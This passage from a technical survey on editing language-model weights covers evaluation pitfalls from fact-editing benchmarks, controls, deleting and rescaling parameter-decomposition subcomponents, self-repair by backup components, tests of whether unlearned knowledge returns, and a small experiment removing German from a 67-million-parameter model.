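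Detecting rare damage also requires a large sample. If a kind of token makes up a fraction p of the text, an editor needs about 3/p tokens to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of that kind. That is 3,000 tokens for a kind that occurs once in a thousand and 300,000 for one that occurs once in a hundred thousand, or more if such tokens cluster in a few documents. Bushnaq and colleagues measured surrounding KL on 50 held-out examples, or at most 2,000 tokens, which is enough to estimate the average but not much of the tail of the distribution.

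Averages of signed quantities can also hide damage because increases and decreases cancel. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, measured how strongly a model preferred a retrieved document's answer to its own remembered one, before and after 1,000 edits to other facts. In a pilot, the preference shifted by −2.70 on average but −6.06 at the median, because large shifts in the other direction cancelled much of the change. The spread across facts fell by more than half. Changes in cross-entropy can cancel in this way, but KL divergence can't because it is never negative.

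### Lessons from editing facts

Researchers have tested edits to stored facts for longer than edits to parameter components, and have made many mistakes that component editors could now avoid. The two kinds of edit are similar. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a 2022 method, changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to one MLP matrix. The added matrix has the same form, dVᵀ, as a component edit.

*CounterFact*, the benchmark that came with ROME, contains 21,919 false statements to insert, such as that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English (it was French). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) defines three scores for it. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score applies the same test to reworded prompts. Specificity is measured on prompts about nearby subjects, such as Montesquieu,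 who also spoke French. It is the share of these prompts on which "French" is still more probable than "English". The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which one low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30 have an ordinary average of 0.75 and a harmonic mean of 0.56.

ROME was very specific by these scores, but the test was too easy. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) put the edited statement in front of each specificity prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They ran this test on ROME, on MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers) and on lightly constrained fine-tuning of one layer. The table shows each method's specificity scores for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters).

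| | Original prompts | With the edited statement in front |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The first row is essential because the extra sentence confuses even the unedited model. But ROME loses far more than that confusion explains, falling from close to the best method to the worst. The equivalent test for a component edit is to put an emoticon or an import line before unrelated text and measure KL divergence on what follows.

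Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also added KL divergence, because specificity compares only two tokens. An edit that moves the Louvre to Rome may also make the model more likely to write "Vatican", for example. KL divergence rose sharply for ROME and MEMIT with the added sentence, but the published values can't be right as defined. For ROME on GPT-2 XL the average is 0.000033, while the gap between the probabilities of the correct and edited answers moved by 0.46 on average, which requires an average KL divergence of at least 0.1. The code may have divided by the size of the vocabulary. If so, the ratios between methods still hold, but anyone who used the printed figures as a standard for "negligible" damage would be off by a factor of about 50,000.

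Test results also depend heavily on which similar inputs are chosen. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) tested SERAC, Mitchell and colleagues' method, which keeps edits in a separate memory and uses a classifier to decide when they apply. SERAC preserved 89.3 per cent of the model's behaviour on questions about neighbouring subjects, but only 33.1 per cent on unrelated questions about the same subject. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested edits with negated prompts. After they edited Llama-3-8B with MEMIT, it gave the new answer on 98 per cent of ordinary CounterFact prompts and on 69 per cent of prompts ending in "is not", where that answer is wrong. They describe a complete collapse for all nine methods on all four datasets, but on one dataset the same model gave the new answer to only 4 to 8 per cent of negated prompts.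 Their main comparison also doesn't include an unedited model, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the edits and how much from the model's general trouble with "not". Even so, the best negative examples contain the same trigger as the target, as these negated prompts do. For the emoticon edit, such examples would be colons in times, ratios and lists.

Editing one fact should also change the facts that depend on it. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built RippleEdits, a benchmark with six kinds of test. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. Four of the tests cover facts that should change, such as who the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson" are, or what jobs Prince's siblings do. The other two cover facts that should stay the same, such as his other siblings and his mother. Methods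 that change the weights averaged only 38 to 66 per cent, even though the benchmark counts only edits that succeeded and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Edited versions of GPT-2 XL got only 34 to 39 per cent of the unrelated facts about the same subject right. When a test failed after a ROME edit, the model gave the old answer only 20 to 27 per cent of the time, and otherwise gave a different wrong answer or none.

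Component edits can have similar consequences. A model that now writes "import numpy as pd" should go on to write "pd.array", or its code won't run. Cohen and colleagues looked no more than two steps from the edited fact, and note that it is unclear how to work out automatically what an edit should and should not affect. An editor will have to list the most important consequences by hand.

Unrealistic testing can also inflate the on-target score. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, edited Llama-2-7B to correct questions that it had got wrong, and then asked those questions in the way that ordinary question-answering tests do. Six methods averaged 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier work. They traced the difference to four habits:

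- using exactly the same prompt for the edit and the test
- teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer instead of its own
- cutting the output off at the length of the correct answer
- giving credit for partly correct answers.

The third made an especially large difference. With ROME on Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell from 95 to 48 per cent when the model had to stop by itself, because it often gave the right answer and then continued with repetition or false statements.

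The measures defined above all use teacher forcing, which means the editor gives both models real text and compares one prediction at a time. These measures can miss small changes that grow when a model writes freely, because an unusual token becomes part of the context for everything after it. An editor should also have both models continue a few hundred prompts and compare the results. For the emoticon edit, this would show whether the model writes one "o" and moves on or keeps writing them.

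Whether a model recalls an edited fact can also depend on the surrounding text. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) introduced the CHED benchmark because distracting text before a prompt can stop a model from recalling the fact. Conversely, *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that models edited on whole passages often failed to recall a fact unless the earlier part of the passage was present. Such tests are slowly becoming normal. For example, *SUIT* (2025) introduces a newer editing method and evaluates it on both CHED and RippleEdits.

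An edit meant to remove knowledge may not erase it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that the original facts remain encoded after editing. A sparse mask on the weights, trained on a small set of edits, brought back the original answers for other edited facts too. Deleting a component could similarly leave the knowledge in place and only block its usual route to the output. If the editor claims that the model has lost the knowledge, the tests need to include an attempt to recover it, for example with different prompts or a little fine-tuning.

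Even a long list of tests can miss something. In Anand's main experiment, 1,000 edits with a cautiously tuned LoRA left Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, unchanged at 0.6275. Yet when the model had to answer from retrieved documents that contradicted each other, its accuracy fell from 0.592 to 0.471, on facts that none of the edits had touched. A routine check on ordinary text would have shown that something was badly wrong, though not what, because the model's perplexity (the exponential of its cross-entropy) tripled from 9.8 to 29.0, a rise in cross-entropy of about 1.1. Anand nevertheless presents the damage as harm that standard tests can't detect. The experiment involved far more edits than anyone has made with parameter components. An editor who plans many should test them together, because Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 successive edits, every method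 except a form of fine-tuning was nearly unusable, with an average accuracy of 9.3 per cent.

### Controls

Good scores on these measures don't show that the decomposition helped. Any small change to that matrix might have done as well, or ordinary fine-tuning might have done better. Each control tests a different explanation for the scores.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| No edit, with the same evaluation | Faults in the evaluation, and prompts that confuse the original model too |
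| Random components | Any edit of this size would have the same effect |
| LoRA on all matrices | Ordinary fine-tuning does the job equally well |
| LoRA on the same matrix only | The choice of matrix explains the result, and the component adds nothing |
| Equal on-target effect | One edit looks cleaner only because it is weaker |
| Separate test data | The edit looks good only on the examples that the editor used to choose it |

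The random control should use real subcomponents. Adding random numbers to the matrix is easier, but it is a weak test even if the total size of the change is the same. The MLP down-projection in the 67-million-parameter model takes inputs with 3,072 dimensions, and a random direction in a space that large is nearly perpendicular to any given activation. It typically responds about 55 times less than a direction of the same length aligned with the activation. As this would suggest, Anand's random control of matched size had almost no effect, so Anand also added noise at five increasing strengths. Even noise that cut the MMLU score to 0.37 harmed the model's judgement of documents less than MEMIT did at an MMLU score of 0.61. This is much better evidence than the matched control that general damage doesn't explain the harm from MEMIT.

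To check a deletion, the editor should delete, for comparison, other living subcomponents of the same matrix that are important about as often as the chosen one. For a rewrite, the editor should give each of them the same new write direction as the chosen subcomponent, scaled so that the typical size of d(V·x) at its firings matches the chosen subcomponent's. The editor needs more than one random subcomponent because a single one might be unusually harmless or damaging. With 19 of them, the chosen subcomponent would beat them all by luck only one time in 20.

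In the 67-million-parameter model, the rank-one LoRA baseline on all 24 decomposed matrices has about 55,000 trainable numbers, while the one on the down-projection alone has 3,840. Rewriting one subcomponent of the down-projection changes 768 numbers, and rescaling it changes one. Bushnaq and colleagues confined their LoRAs to the matrix they had edited by hand, which is the right control for location. They trained one on 10 examples and another on 947, which also shows how much the comparison depends on the amount of training data. But an editor deciding whether to use a component edit at all also needs a comparison with the unrestricted LoRA.

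A fair comparison should also count the data behind the component edit, including the text used for the decomposition and the examples read to find the right subcomponent. A LoRA has its own advantage if its training penalises changes on the same kind of text as the test. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their LoRA on the 20 tokens either side of each firing, the same text that surrounding KL covers, so global KL is the more independent test.

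Any of these comparisons can mislead if the edits differ in strength, so it is better to run each method at many strengths and compare side effects where the on-target effects match. Suppose a component edit raises the probability of "o" to 0.9 with a mean KL divergence of 0.04, and a LoRA raises it to 0.6 with 0.02. The LoRA has the lower KL divergence at these strengths, but halving the strength of the component edit would reduce its KL divergence to about 0.01, because KL divergence grows with the square of the change when changes are small. If the weaker edit still gave "o" a probability of 0.6, it would be the better of the two. Bushnaq and colleagues vary the strength of the manual edit through the length of the new write vector, and that of the LoRA through the weight of the KL penalty.

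The editor needs three separate sets of text: one for choosing the subcomponent, one for setting the strength, and one for the final test. Without the third, the result will look too good. If 200 subcomponents all cause the same damage and each measurement has some random error, the best-looking one will appear about 2.7 standard errors better than it really is. The editor should split the text by document, because passages from the same document often repeat each other. If the editor changes the edit in response to the final test, that text becomes part of the selection data, and the next version needs a new test set.

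## Removing components

The simplest edit subtracts a subcomponent from its matrix and leaves the rest of the model alone:

W′ = W − UVᵀ

An editor can subtract several subcomponents at once, from one matrix or from many. The complementary operation keeps a chosen set S and discards everything else, including the Delta component:

W′ = Σ UᵢVᵢᵀ, summed over the subcomponents i in S

Deleting the chosen subcomponents tests whether a behaviour needs them when the rest of the model is intact. Keeping only those subcomponents tests whether they are enough to produce the behaviour on their own. A set of subcomponents can pass either test and fail the other, and both cases have been found in small language models.

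### Erasing "np" and "pd"

Vigouroux and Sharkey's main deletion experiment used a 12-layer transformer with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They ran tPD on these two lines and found 248 subcomponents across 72 matrices. Then they deleted each subcomponent individually and measured the KL divergence on both lines.

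Some subcomponents mattered only for the numpy line, some only for the pandas line, and some for both. Every subcomponent mattered for at least one line, because tPD leaves all other mechanisms in the Delta component. Some of those that mattered for both were also active on a lot of other text. A few, for example, activate at the beginning of every line. Deleting these broadly active subcomponents visibly raised the 99th percentile of KL divergence on general text. The subcomponents that mattered for only one line were highly specific to it.

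Deleting these subcomponents completely suppressed the completion ("np" or "pd") of the line they served. On other text, the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. A KL divergence of 0.01 limits the change in any token's probability to about 0.07.

Doing the same subtraction with any subcomponent from the naive decomposition, which was trained only on the two lines, caused heavy side effects because that decomposition's read directions were largely arbitrary.

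The evidence that the edit worked is narrower than the evidence that it did little harm. Vigouroux and Sharkey measured the erasure only on the bare three-token prompts, so it is less certain that the edit also removes "np" when the import line is halfway down a real Python file. They compared the edit with the naive decomposition but not with a LoRA or with randomly chosen subcomponents. They describe these completions as a relatively easy target, since each is a short memorized sequence tied to particular tokens. They expect removing knowledge about the world to take more work, both in choosing the target text and in designing the edit.

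### Keeping only the CSS parts

CSS is a much broader target than two import lines. tPD had found 1,638 subcomponents for it in the 67-million-parameter model. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a model from only these subcomponents to test whether they were enough to write CSS. They ran it on code in several languages from The Stack, a public collection of source code, and on English from Wikipedia.

The CSS-only model's KL divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language. Its predictions outside CSS tended to collapse onto a single token, which was "the" for English and "count" for Python.

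A KL divergence of 0.6 is still a large gap. Where the original model is certain of the next token, the edited model gives that token a probability of about 0.55. Comments may account for some of the gap, since they were stripped from the training text but appear in at least some of the files in The Stack. The training for this run included a loss for almost exactly this situation, with every subcomponent fully on and the Delta component off, so the CSS score mostly confirms that the training carried over to new files. The collapse on English is also unsurprising, since a model that has lost most of its weights should do badly on almost anything. The difference between the two scores is more informative than either one alone, because it shows that the 1,638 subcomponents are far better suited to CSS than to other text.

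Subtracting the same 1,638 subcomponents from the full model would remove more than CSS, because some of them are general machinery that everything else also needs, such as the machinery for attending to the previous token. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore deleted only subcomponents from their shortlist of CSS-specific ones.

Vigouroux and Sharkey illustrate the results with three subcomponents. One helps predict the hyphen after a CSS keyword. Another helps predict units such as "px", "em" and "%" after a number. The third is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, which is surprising for such a simple pattern. They conjecture that these subcomponents also encode some information about being inside a CSS file, but do not explain how. Deleting any of the three made the model's predictions worse on CSS and left its predictions on other languages unchanged.

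They subtracted these subcomponents one at a time, so each deletion removed a single habit of CSS writing. They don't report subtracting the whole shortlist together, which removing CSS as a skill would require. Small side effects could add up across the combined deletions. Suppose 20 deletions each cause a KL divergence of 0.001 on Python. The total should be around 0.02 if their effects on the logits are unrelated, but it could reach 0.4 if the effects all point the same way, because KL divergence grows with the square of the change.

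### Deleting parts of a bracket prediction

In the same 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues deleted two MLP subcomponents on the prompt "< u , v", which had the largest direct attributions to the prediction of ">". One is in the down-projection of the last layer's MLP, and the other is in the down-projection of the third layer's MLP.

| Deleted | Probability of ">" | Odds of ">" divided by |
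|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 | 1 |
| Last-layer subcomponent | 0.158 | 6.4 |
| Third-layer subcomponent | 0.243 | 3.8 |
| Both | 0.046 | 25 |

The last column is calculated from the probabilities (the odds are p/(1 − p)). If two deletions act independently on a logit, the figure for deleting both should be the product of their separate figures. Here 6.4 × 3.8 is about 24, very close to the 25 for the joint deletion. So each subcomponent contributes roughly as much whether or not the other is present, and neither seems to be a backup for the other. If they were backups, the joint figure would be much larger than the product.

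The lost probability went mostly to other delimiters, such as ")". The model apparently still represented that something was open, but no longer which kind of bracket it was. On this prompt, the edit would succeed if the aim were to stop the model from closing angle brackets, but fail if the aim were to stop it from closing brackets at all. Bushnaq and colleagues made the deletions to explain a prediction, so they didn't measure side effects on other text. The result therefore doesn't show how targeted the deletions are.

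The bracket study also found that deleting subcomponents can have a large effect in the full model and almost none in a reduced one. A search with an adversary found 158 subcomponents that matter for the prediction, including five in the second layer's attention output matrix. When Bushnaq and colleagues deleted that matrix's subcomponents from the full model at the token "v", the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they deleted them from a reduced model containing only the subcomponents found by the search, the probability stayed at almost exactly 1. This is probably because the reduced model lacks the parts that would have raised the probability of other tokens, so even weak support for ">" is enough. Testing only the reduced model would have made the five subcomponents look dispensable.

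### Backups

Deleting a part from the full model can lead to the opposite error, where the part looks dispensable because another part has the same effect. Suppose two mechanisms each add 6 to the logit of "np", and its only serious competitor has a logit of 0. With both mechanisms, the probability of "np" is 0.99999. Deleting one lowers it only to 0.9975, because the softmax is nearly saturated. Deleting both lowers it to 0.5. An editor who tested each deletion separately would see a KL divergence of about 0.002 each time and might discard both candidates.

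The decomposition itself can hide one of the two mechanisms. Only one has to stay on to reproduce the output, so the importance penalty favours giving the other a causal importance of zero. The adversary can't expose this, since the model still predicts "np" under every combination that includes the first mechanism. In VPD, the second mechanism should still exist among the subcomponents, because the Delta component is small, but it won't appear on a shortlist based on causal importance. In tPD, it can end up in the Delta component, where the editor has nothing to delete. Methods for finding circuits in terms of heads or layers have a similar problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate and shows that one common family of methods finds only some of its branches, or none if the method relies on linear estimates.

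Some backup components do little until another component fails, and the way they then compensate is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer was removed, another increased its own effect to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) from Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and measured the effects on a million tokens of The Pile. Many heads in the later layers had backups, as did many later-layer heads in models of other sizes and families. The repair was usually incomplete, leaving a small but noticeable change in the output.

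GPT-2 small, which is about the size of the 12-layer model above, has a well-studied example of heads compensating for others that are removed. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help to write "Mary", whose logit is 2.57 higher than that of "John". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads reduces this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three together with these backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

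These studies removed whole heads or layers, so they don't show how often a single rank-one subcomponent has a backup. Also, the subcomponents VPD finds in attention matrices typically span several heads.

Vigouroux and Sharkey test for backups by comparing each deletion's effect in the full model with its effect in the bare circuit of active subcomponents. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which first mapped the "Mary" circuit, used an earlier and stricter test. It required that the circuit and the full model perform about equally well after any set of the circuit's parts is removed from both. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of parts, so in practice people test a sample of them.

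The toy copying network served as a positive control because its two attention layers were certain to back each other up. As expected, the test flagged many subcomponents in those layers.

The test is much less conclusive on the real decompositions. It showed signs of backups for CSS, which suggest that some of the model's CSS ability may be in the Delta component, where deleting components from the shortlist can't remove it. Vigouroux and Sharkey call this evidence preliminary and the question "far from settled".

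The test works only if the compensation is nearly total. Once a deletion noticeably disturbs the full model, the two KL divergences are no longer comparable. On the numpy line, as in the bracket example, deletions often did more damage in the full model than in the circuit. The test will mostly miss partial repair, which seems to be the usual kind in larger models. It can also miss a backup in the Delta component if the circuit already contains two copies of the same mechanism, because deleting one of those copies then does little in either model.

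For the import lines, where the test showed no sign of backups, the successful erasure is probably better evidence. The deletions were made in the full model, so any backup able to produce "np" on that prompt could have done so. There could still be backups that work only in longer contexts.

If a behaviour survives a deletion, the editor can search for what has taken over. Gong and colleagues delete each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the known heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect of deleting them grows. On the "Mary" circuit, this ranking put a known backup above an unrelated head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. The ranking failed when they started by removing three other heads instead, even though this did similar damage, which suggests that it was detecting backups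 for the particular heads removed. The same comparison should work for subcomponents that write into the residual stream. It can't rank a mechanism hidden in tPD's Delta component, but running tPD again on the edited model might reveal the mechanism, since the model's behaviour would now depend on it.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

An edit can stop a behaviour on every test prompt and still leave the information behind it in the weights. This matters most when the aim is to remove something dangerous, because anyone with access to the weights could try to restore it by further training. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. If the true answer to a question had been different, the weights left after the edit should not be predictably different. By this standard, erasing "np" from the import line almost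 certainly doesn't remove the abbreviation. If programmers had settled on "nu" instead, the model would have learned to expect "nu.array" throughout Python files, and the weights left after the edit would still reflect that.

To test whether erased facts are still in the model, Deeb and Roger split them at random into two sets, retrain the model on one set, and test it on the other. Retraining on all the facts would be a poor test because it could teach them again. The facts have to be independent, like the years of unrelated historical events, so that learning some of them doesn't help with the rest. If the retrained model gets facts in the second set right, it must have held them all along. The test works because unlearning methods tend to suppress a whole group of facts in the same way, and retraining on some of them undoes the suppression of the others.

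They tried this on three unlearning methods, mainly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, as long as the unlearning hadn't badly damaged the model's other abilities. Birthdays added by fine-tuning were easier to remove, with recovery rates below 35 per cent for two of the methods. Tests on recently added facts may therefore make a method look better than it is.

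*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that a model recovers forgotten material more readily when it is retrained on text with a similar sentence structure than on text about a similar topic. Retraining with LoRA also brought the material back faster than retraining all the weights. A thorough test of an erased import line would therefore include LoRA training on other lines of the form "import … as".

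Researchers can also look for leftover knowledge without retraining the model. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used a simple linear readout of a model's activations to recover information about supposedly forgotten data. The more of this information remained, the more vulnerable the model tended to be to attacks that reconstruct the data. If a readout recovers nothing, the model may still have the knowledge. Deeb and Roger point to an unlearned model on which such readouts did poorly, although carefully written prompts could still extract the knowledge.

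Neither Vigouroux and Sharkey nor Bushnaq and colleagues report retraining a model after deleting components, and nobody else appears to have published such a test. Deletion might withstand retraining better than ordinary unlearning because it removes weights instead of training the model to suppress an answer, but this is only a guess.

Import lines would be a convenient place to start. An editor could delete the subcomponents for a dozen abbreviations, retrain the model on half of the lines and test it on the rest. Arbitrary abbreviations such as "sns" for the seaborn library would work best, because a model could partly predict "np" from the name "numpy". Testing the model on invented libraries with invented abbreviations would show how well it can predict abbreviations from names alone.

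However, a low recovery rate would need careful interpretation. Deeb and Roger warn that their test may fail if each fact is hidden in a separate part of the model, because retraining on some facts then need not uncover the others. Deleting a different subcomponent for each abbreviation could create this situation.

Skills are harder to test than facts because they don't divide into independent pieces. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example. The same is true of CSS, since a model retrained on some CSS files will learn things that help with all the others. One could measure how quickly the edited model relearns CSS, but interpreting the speed requires a baseline. The edited model has only 67 million parameters, so it would be feasible to train a second copy from scratch on the same data without the CSS, and then teach CSS to both. If the edited model learned it much faster than the second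 copy, the deletion had left much of the skill in place.

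## Rescaling a component

Deleting a subcomponent multiplies it by 0. An editor can also let training choose the multiplier, which gives a very restricted kind of fine-tuning. The editor picks a few subcomponents, gives each a scale factor s, and freezes every other number in the model:

W′ = W + (s₁ − 1)U₁V₁ᵀ + … + (s_k − 1)U_kV_kᵀ

Every s starts at 1, where the edit changes nothing, and gradient descent then adjusts it. A value above 1 amplifies the subcomponent, and a value between 0 and 1 weakens it. A negative value inverts it, so it subtracts U from the output where it used to add U. At s = −1, the change is twice as large as at s = 0, which deletes the subcomponent.

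Training can't make a subcomponent read or write anything new, because U and V stay fixed. The model can only learn to do more or less of what it already does. This may be less limiting than it sounds, since researchers often speculate that much of fine-tuning just turns existing skills up or down. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some support for this. It compares neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons before fine-tuning, and concludes that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had.

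*LOFIT*, a fine-tuning method from 2024, already used learned scale factors. It trains them on the outputs of attention heads and uses the largest to decide which heads to fine-tune. A parameter decomposition offers units smaller than attention heads, and a person can read their labels before training starts.

Fitting a single scale factor takes very little data. The factor's gradient is the sum of (V·x)(U·g) over the training tokens, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Every token helps fit the same number, so a handful of tokens may be enough. Training a rank-one LoRA also requires learning its read and write directions, and a few German tokens are unlikely to be enough to separate what is German about them from what is peculiar to the sentence they came from.

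### Removing German from a small model

Lucius Bushnaq, one of VPD's developers, tried this in June 2026 on the 67-million-parameter model and its existing decomposition. He aimed to destroy the model's ability to predict German, apparently its strongest foreign language, while keeping its English. This was a hackathon project at Goodfire, written up as an informal post, and AI agents ran the experiments.

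The training objective raises cross-entropy on German up to a cap, while a KL penalty keeps the predictions on English close to the original model's. The text in both languages came from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. Bushnaq limited the German text to budgets of between 2 and 2,048 tokens but did not limit the English. Each setting had nine runs with different random seeds and different blocks of German text. The test data included held-out Europarl text in German, French, Spanish and Italian, all with matching content, so topic can't explain differences between languages. It also included English from The Pile and a set of code files.

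German counted as removed when its cross-entropy reached chance, which is the score of a model that gives every token the same probability. The target model that Bushnaq and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so chance is

−ln(1/50,277) = ln 50,277 ≈ 10.83 nats

A nat is the unit of cross-entropy when the logarithm is natural. This target is very demanding, because a model that predicted German tokens only from how common they are would do better than chance. An edit that reaches 10.83 nats therefore makes the model worse at predicting German than that simple model.

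The limit on damage to English was a rise in cross-entropy of about 0.10 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 10 per cent on average. That isn't negligible for this model, since random masking raises cross-entropy only slightly more.

Bushnaq began with 16 subcomponents, chosen by a ranking, and trained their scale factors together. With little German text, this edit reduced the model's performance on German to chance while damaging English less than a rank-one LoRA on all 24 matrices did. As the amount of German text grew, the LoRA caught up and eventually did better, which is unsurprising because it has thousands of times as many trainable numbers.

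Bushnaq mistakenly told the agent to preserve English, rather than everything except German, and didn't notice until much later. The agent therefore collected only English text for the KL penalty, so nothing in the training data favoured removing only German over removing every foreign language. With 2,048 German tokens, both the LoRA and the 16-component edit often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian. Some of the LoRAs also badly damaged its performance on English from The Pile, despite doing well on the English they were trained on.

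Surprisingly, both methods spared code, although the training data contained none. Bushnaq suggests that code may not count as foreign text for these subcomponents. The LoRA may have spared code because the original model gives some probability to code even on English text, which would let the KL penalty protect code too. It may also help that programmers mostly use English words in their code.

### Switching to one component

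The automatic labels suggested why the component edit had spread to other languages. Of the 16 labels, 13 described foreign text in general, another listed German with Swedish and Finnish, and only one named German alone. That label belonged to a subcomponent of the last layer's value matrix. Bushnaq dropped the other 15 subcomponents and trained only this one's scale factor.

With this one number, about 4 German tokens were enough to reduce performance on German to chance with under 0.10 nats of damage to English. The LoRAs on all 24 matrices needed 32 tokens. The last two columns of the table are for runs with 2,048 German tokens.

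| Edit | Trainable numbers | German tokens needed | French and Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent, inverted | 1 | About 4 | Almost untouched | Damaged |
| Rank-1 LoRA on the same matrix | 1,536 | More than 4, fewer than 32 | Large damage | Large damage |
| Rank-1 LoRA on all 24 matrices | About 55,000 | 32 | Often large damage | Often large damage |
| Rank-4 LoRA on all 24 matrices | About 221,000 | 32 | Less damage than rank 1, but still clear | Less damage than rank 1, but still clear |

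The LoRA on the same matrix controls for location. Starting in the right matrix reduced the amount of German the LoRA needed, but it did not protect the other languages, and the LoRA also did small but noticeable damage on the English test text. So the protection must come from the subcomponent's fixed read and write directions, which prevent training from building a general "not English" edit. It is less clear why the rank-4 LoRAs did less damage than the rank-1 LoRAs, which surprised Bushnaq.

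Some training runs removed German by inverting the single subcomponent, and others by amplifying it enormously. Both work, probably because earlier training had already set the subcomponent to about the best strength for predicting German, so a large enough change in either direction makes the predictions worse.

Inverting the subcomponent worked better than amplifying it. The change at each token is (s − 1)U(V·x), and V·x is small on English but unlikely to be exactly zero. Inverting from s = 1 to −3 would add 4 times that small response with the sign reversed, while amplifying to 30 would add 29 times the response. Performance on German fell to chance only after s went below zero, so deleting the subcomponent (s = 0) would probably not have been enough. A negative s is outside the range of masks that VPD uses in training.

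The subcomponent's position in the model may also have helped. A value matrix determines what attention carries from each token to later ones, so this subcomponent presumably passes on a signal that the text is German, and inverting it reverses that signal. Because the subcomponent is in the last attention block, the change can't alter where the model attends and can only affect the final MLP and the prediction.

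The damage to Italian remained. Bushnaq suspected that the label was wrong and asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to investigate. Claude found that the subcomponent wasn't purely German, and a brief look at some examples seemed to confirm this. An editor who had trusted the label and tested only French and Spanish would have thought the edit was targeted.

### What the German result is worth

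The 4 tokens are only a tiny part of the German text behind the edit. If one in a thousand of the 13 billion tokens that VPD processed was German, the decomposition used 13 million German tokens, and labelling also required reading examples. Bushnaq admits that the comparison is "cheating" for this reason. The count of 4 also excludes the separate Europarl text used to choose the learning rates, though that text was used for the LoRAs too. The low figure therefore matters mainly to someone who already has a decomposition and can reuse it for many edits.

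The advantage on French and Spanish depends partly on the mistake in the objective. A LoRA with a penalty on changes to French, Spanish and Italian might have preserved them too, but Bushnaq doesn't report trying one. Still, this kind of mistake is easy to make, because nobody can list everything an edit should preserve. When the list is incomplete, being able to read the labels and drop 15 subcomponents is an advantage.

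Bushnaq also switched to editing one subcomponent after the larger edit had gone wrong, and then tested the new edit on the same languages. The nine seeds vary the German text but not the language to be removed, so they don't show how often a decomposition contains a component this suitable. Trying the same procedure on French or Spanish would help answer that. Rescaling other subcomponents of the same value matrix would show how much of the result depends on this particular one.

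Another way to choose components is to train many scale factors at once and penalise any movement away from 1, so that training changes only a few. Bushnaq made a preliminary attempt that seemed to work, but did not follow it up properly. A more ambitious proposal is to train U and V as well, but let them change only along the read and write directions of other chosen subcomponents. The model could then learn new connections within a plan a person had set in advance.

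Rescaling the component doesn't remove German from the weights in the strict sense that Deeb and Roger use, because setting one number back to 1 restores it completely. Ordinary unlearning often has a similar weakness. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous cybersecurity knowledge rather than remove it.

### Whether a sparse autoencoder would do as well

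A reader of the post asked whether an SAE would have given the same result, since it would also have been trained on plenty of German and can have labelled features. Bushnaq replied that the equivalent edit isn't obvious, because SAE features are directions in the activations, not pieces of the weights. A LoRA with one vector fixed to a feature's direction would leave the other vector free, which gives it many more trainable numbers. The alternative is a steering vector, which an editor adds to the activations while the model runs. A constant steering vector might disturb text that contains no German.

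There is a closer equivalent, however. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, remove a feature by subtracting the part of each activation x that lies along the feature's direction f, scaled to length 1:

x′ = x − f(f·x)

For a matrix W that reads x (ignoring any normalisation in between), this is the same as a rank-one edit to the weights:

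Wx′ = (W − (Wf)fᵀ)x

The read direction is f and the write direction is Wf, so the matrix determines the vector that Bushnaq thought would be free. Multiplying the subtracted term by 1 − s gives a scale factor that an editor could train in the same way as the German subcomponent's. Nobody appears to have compared the two.

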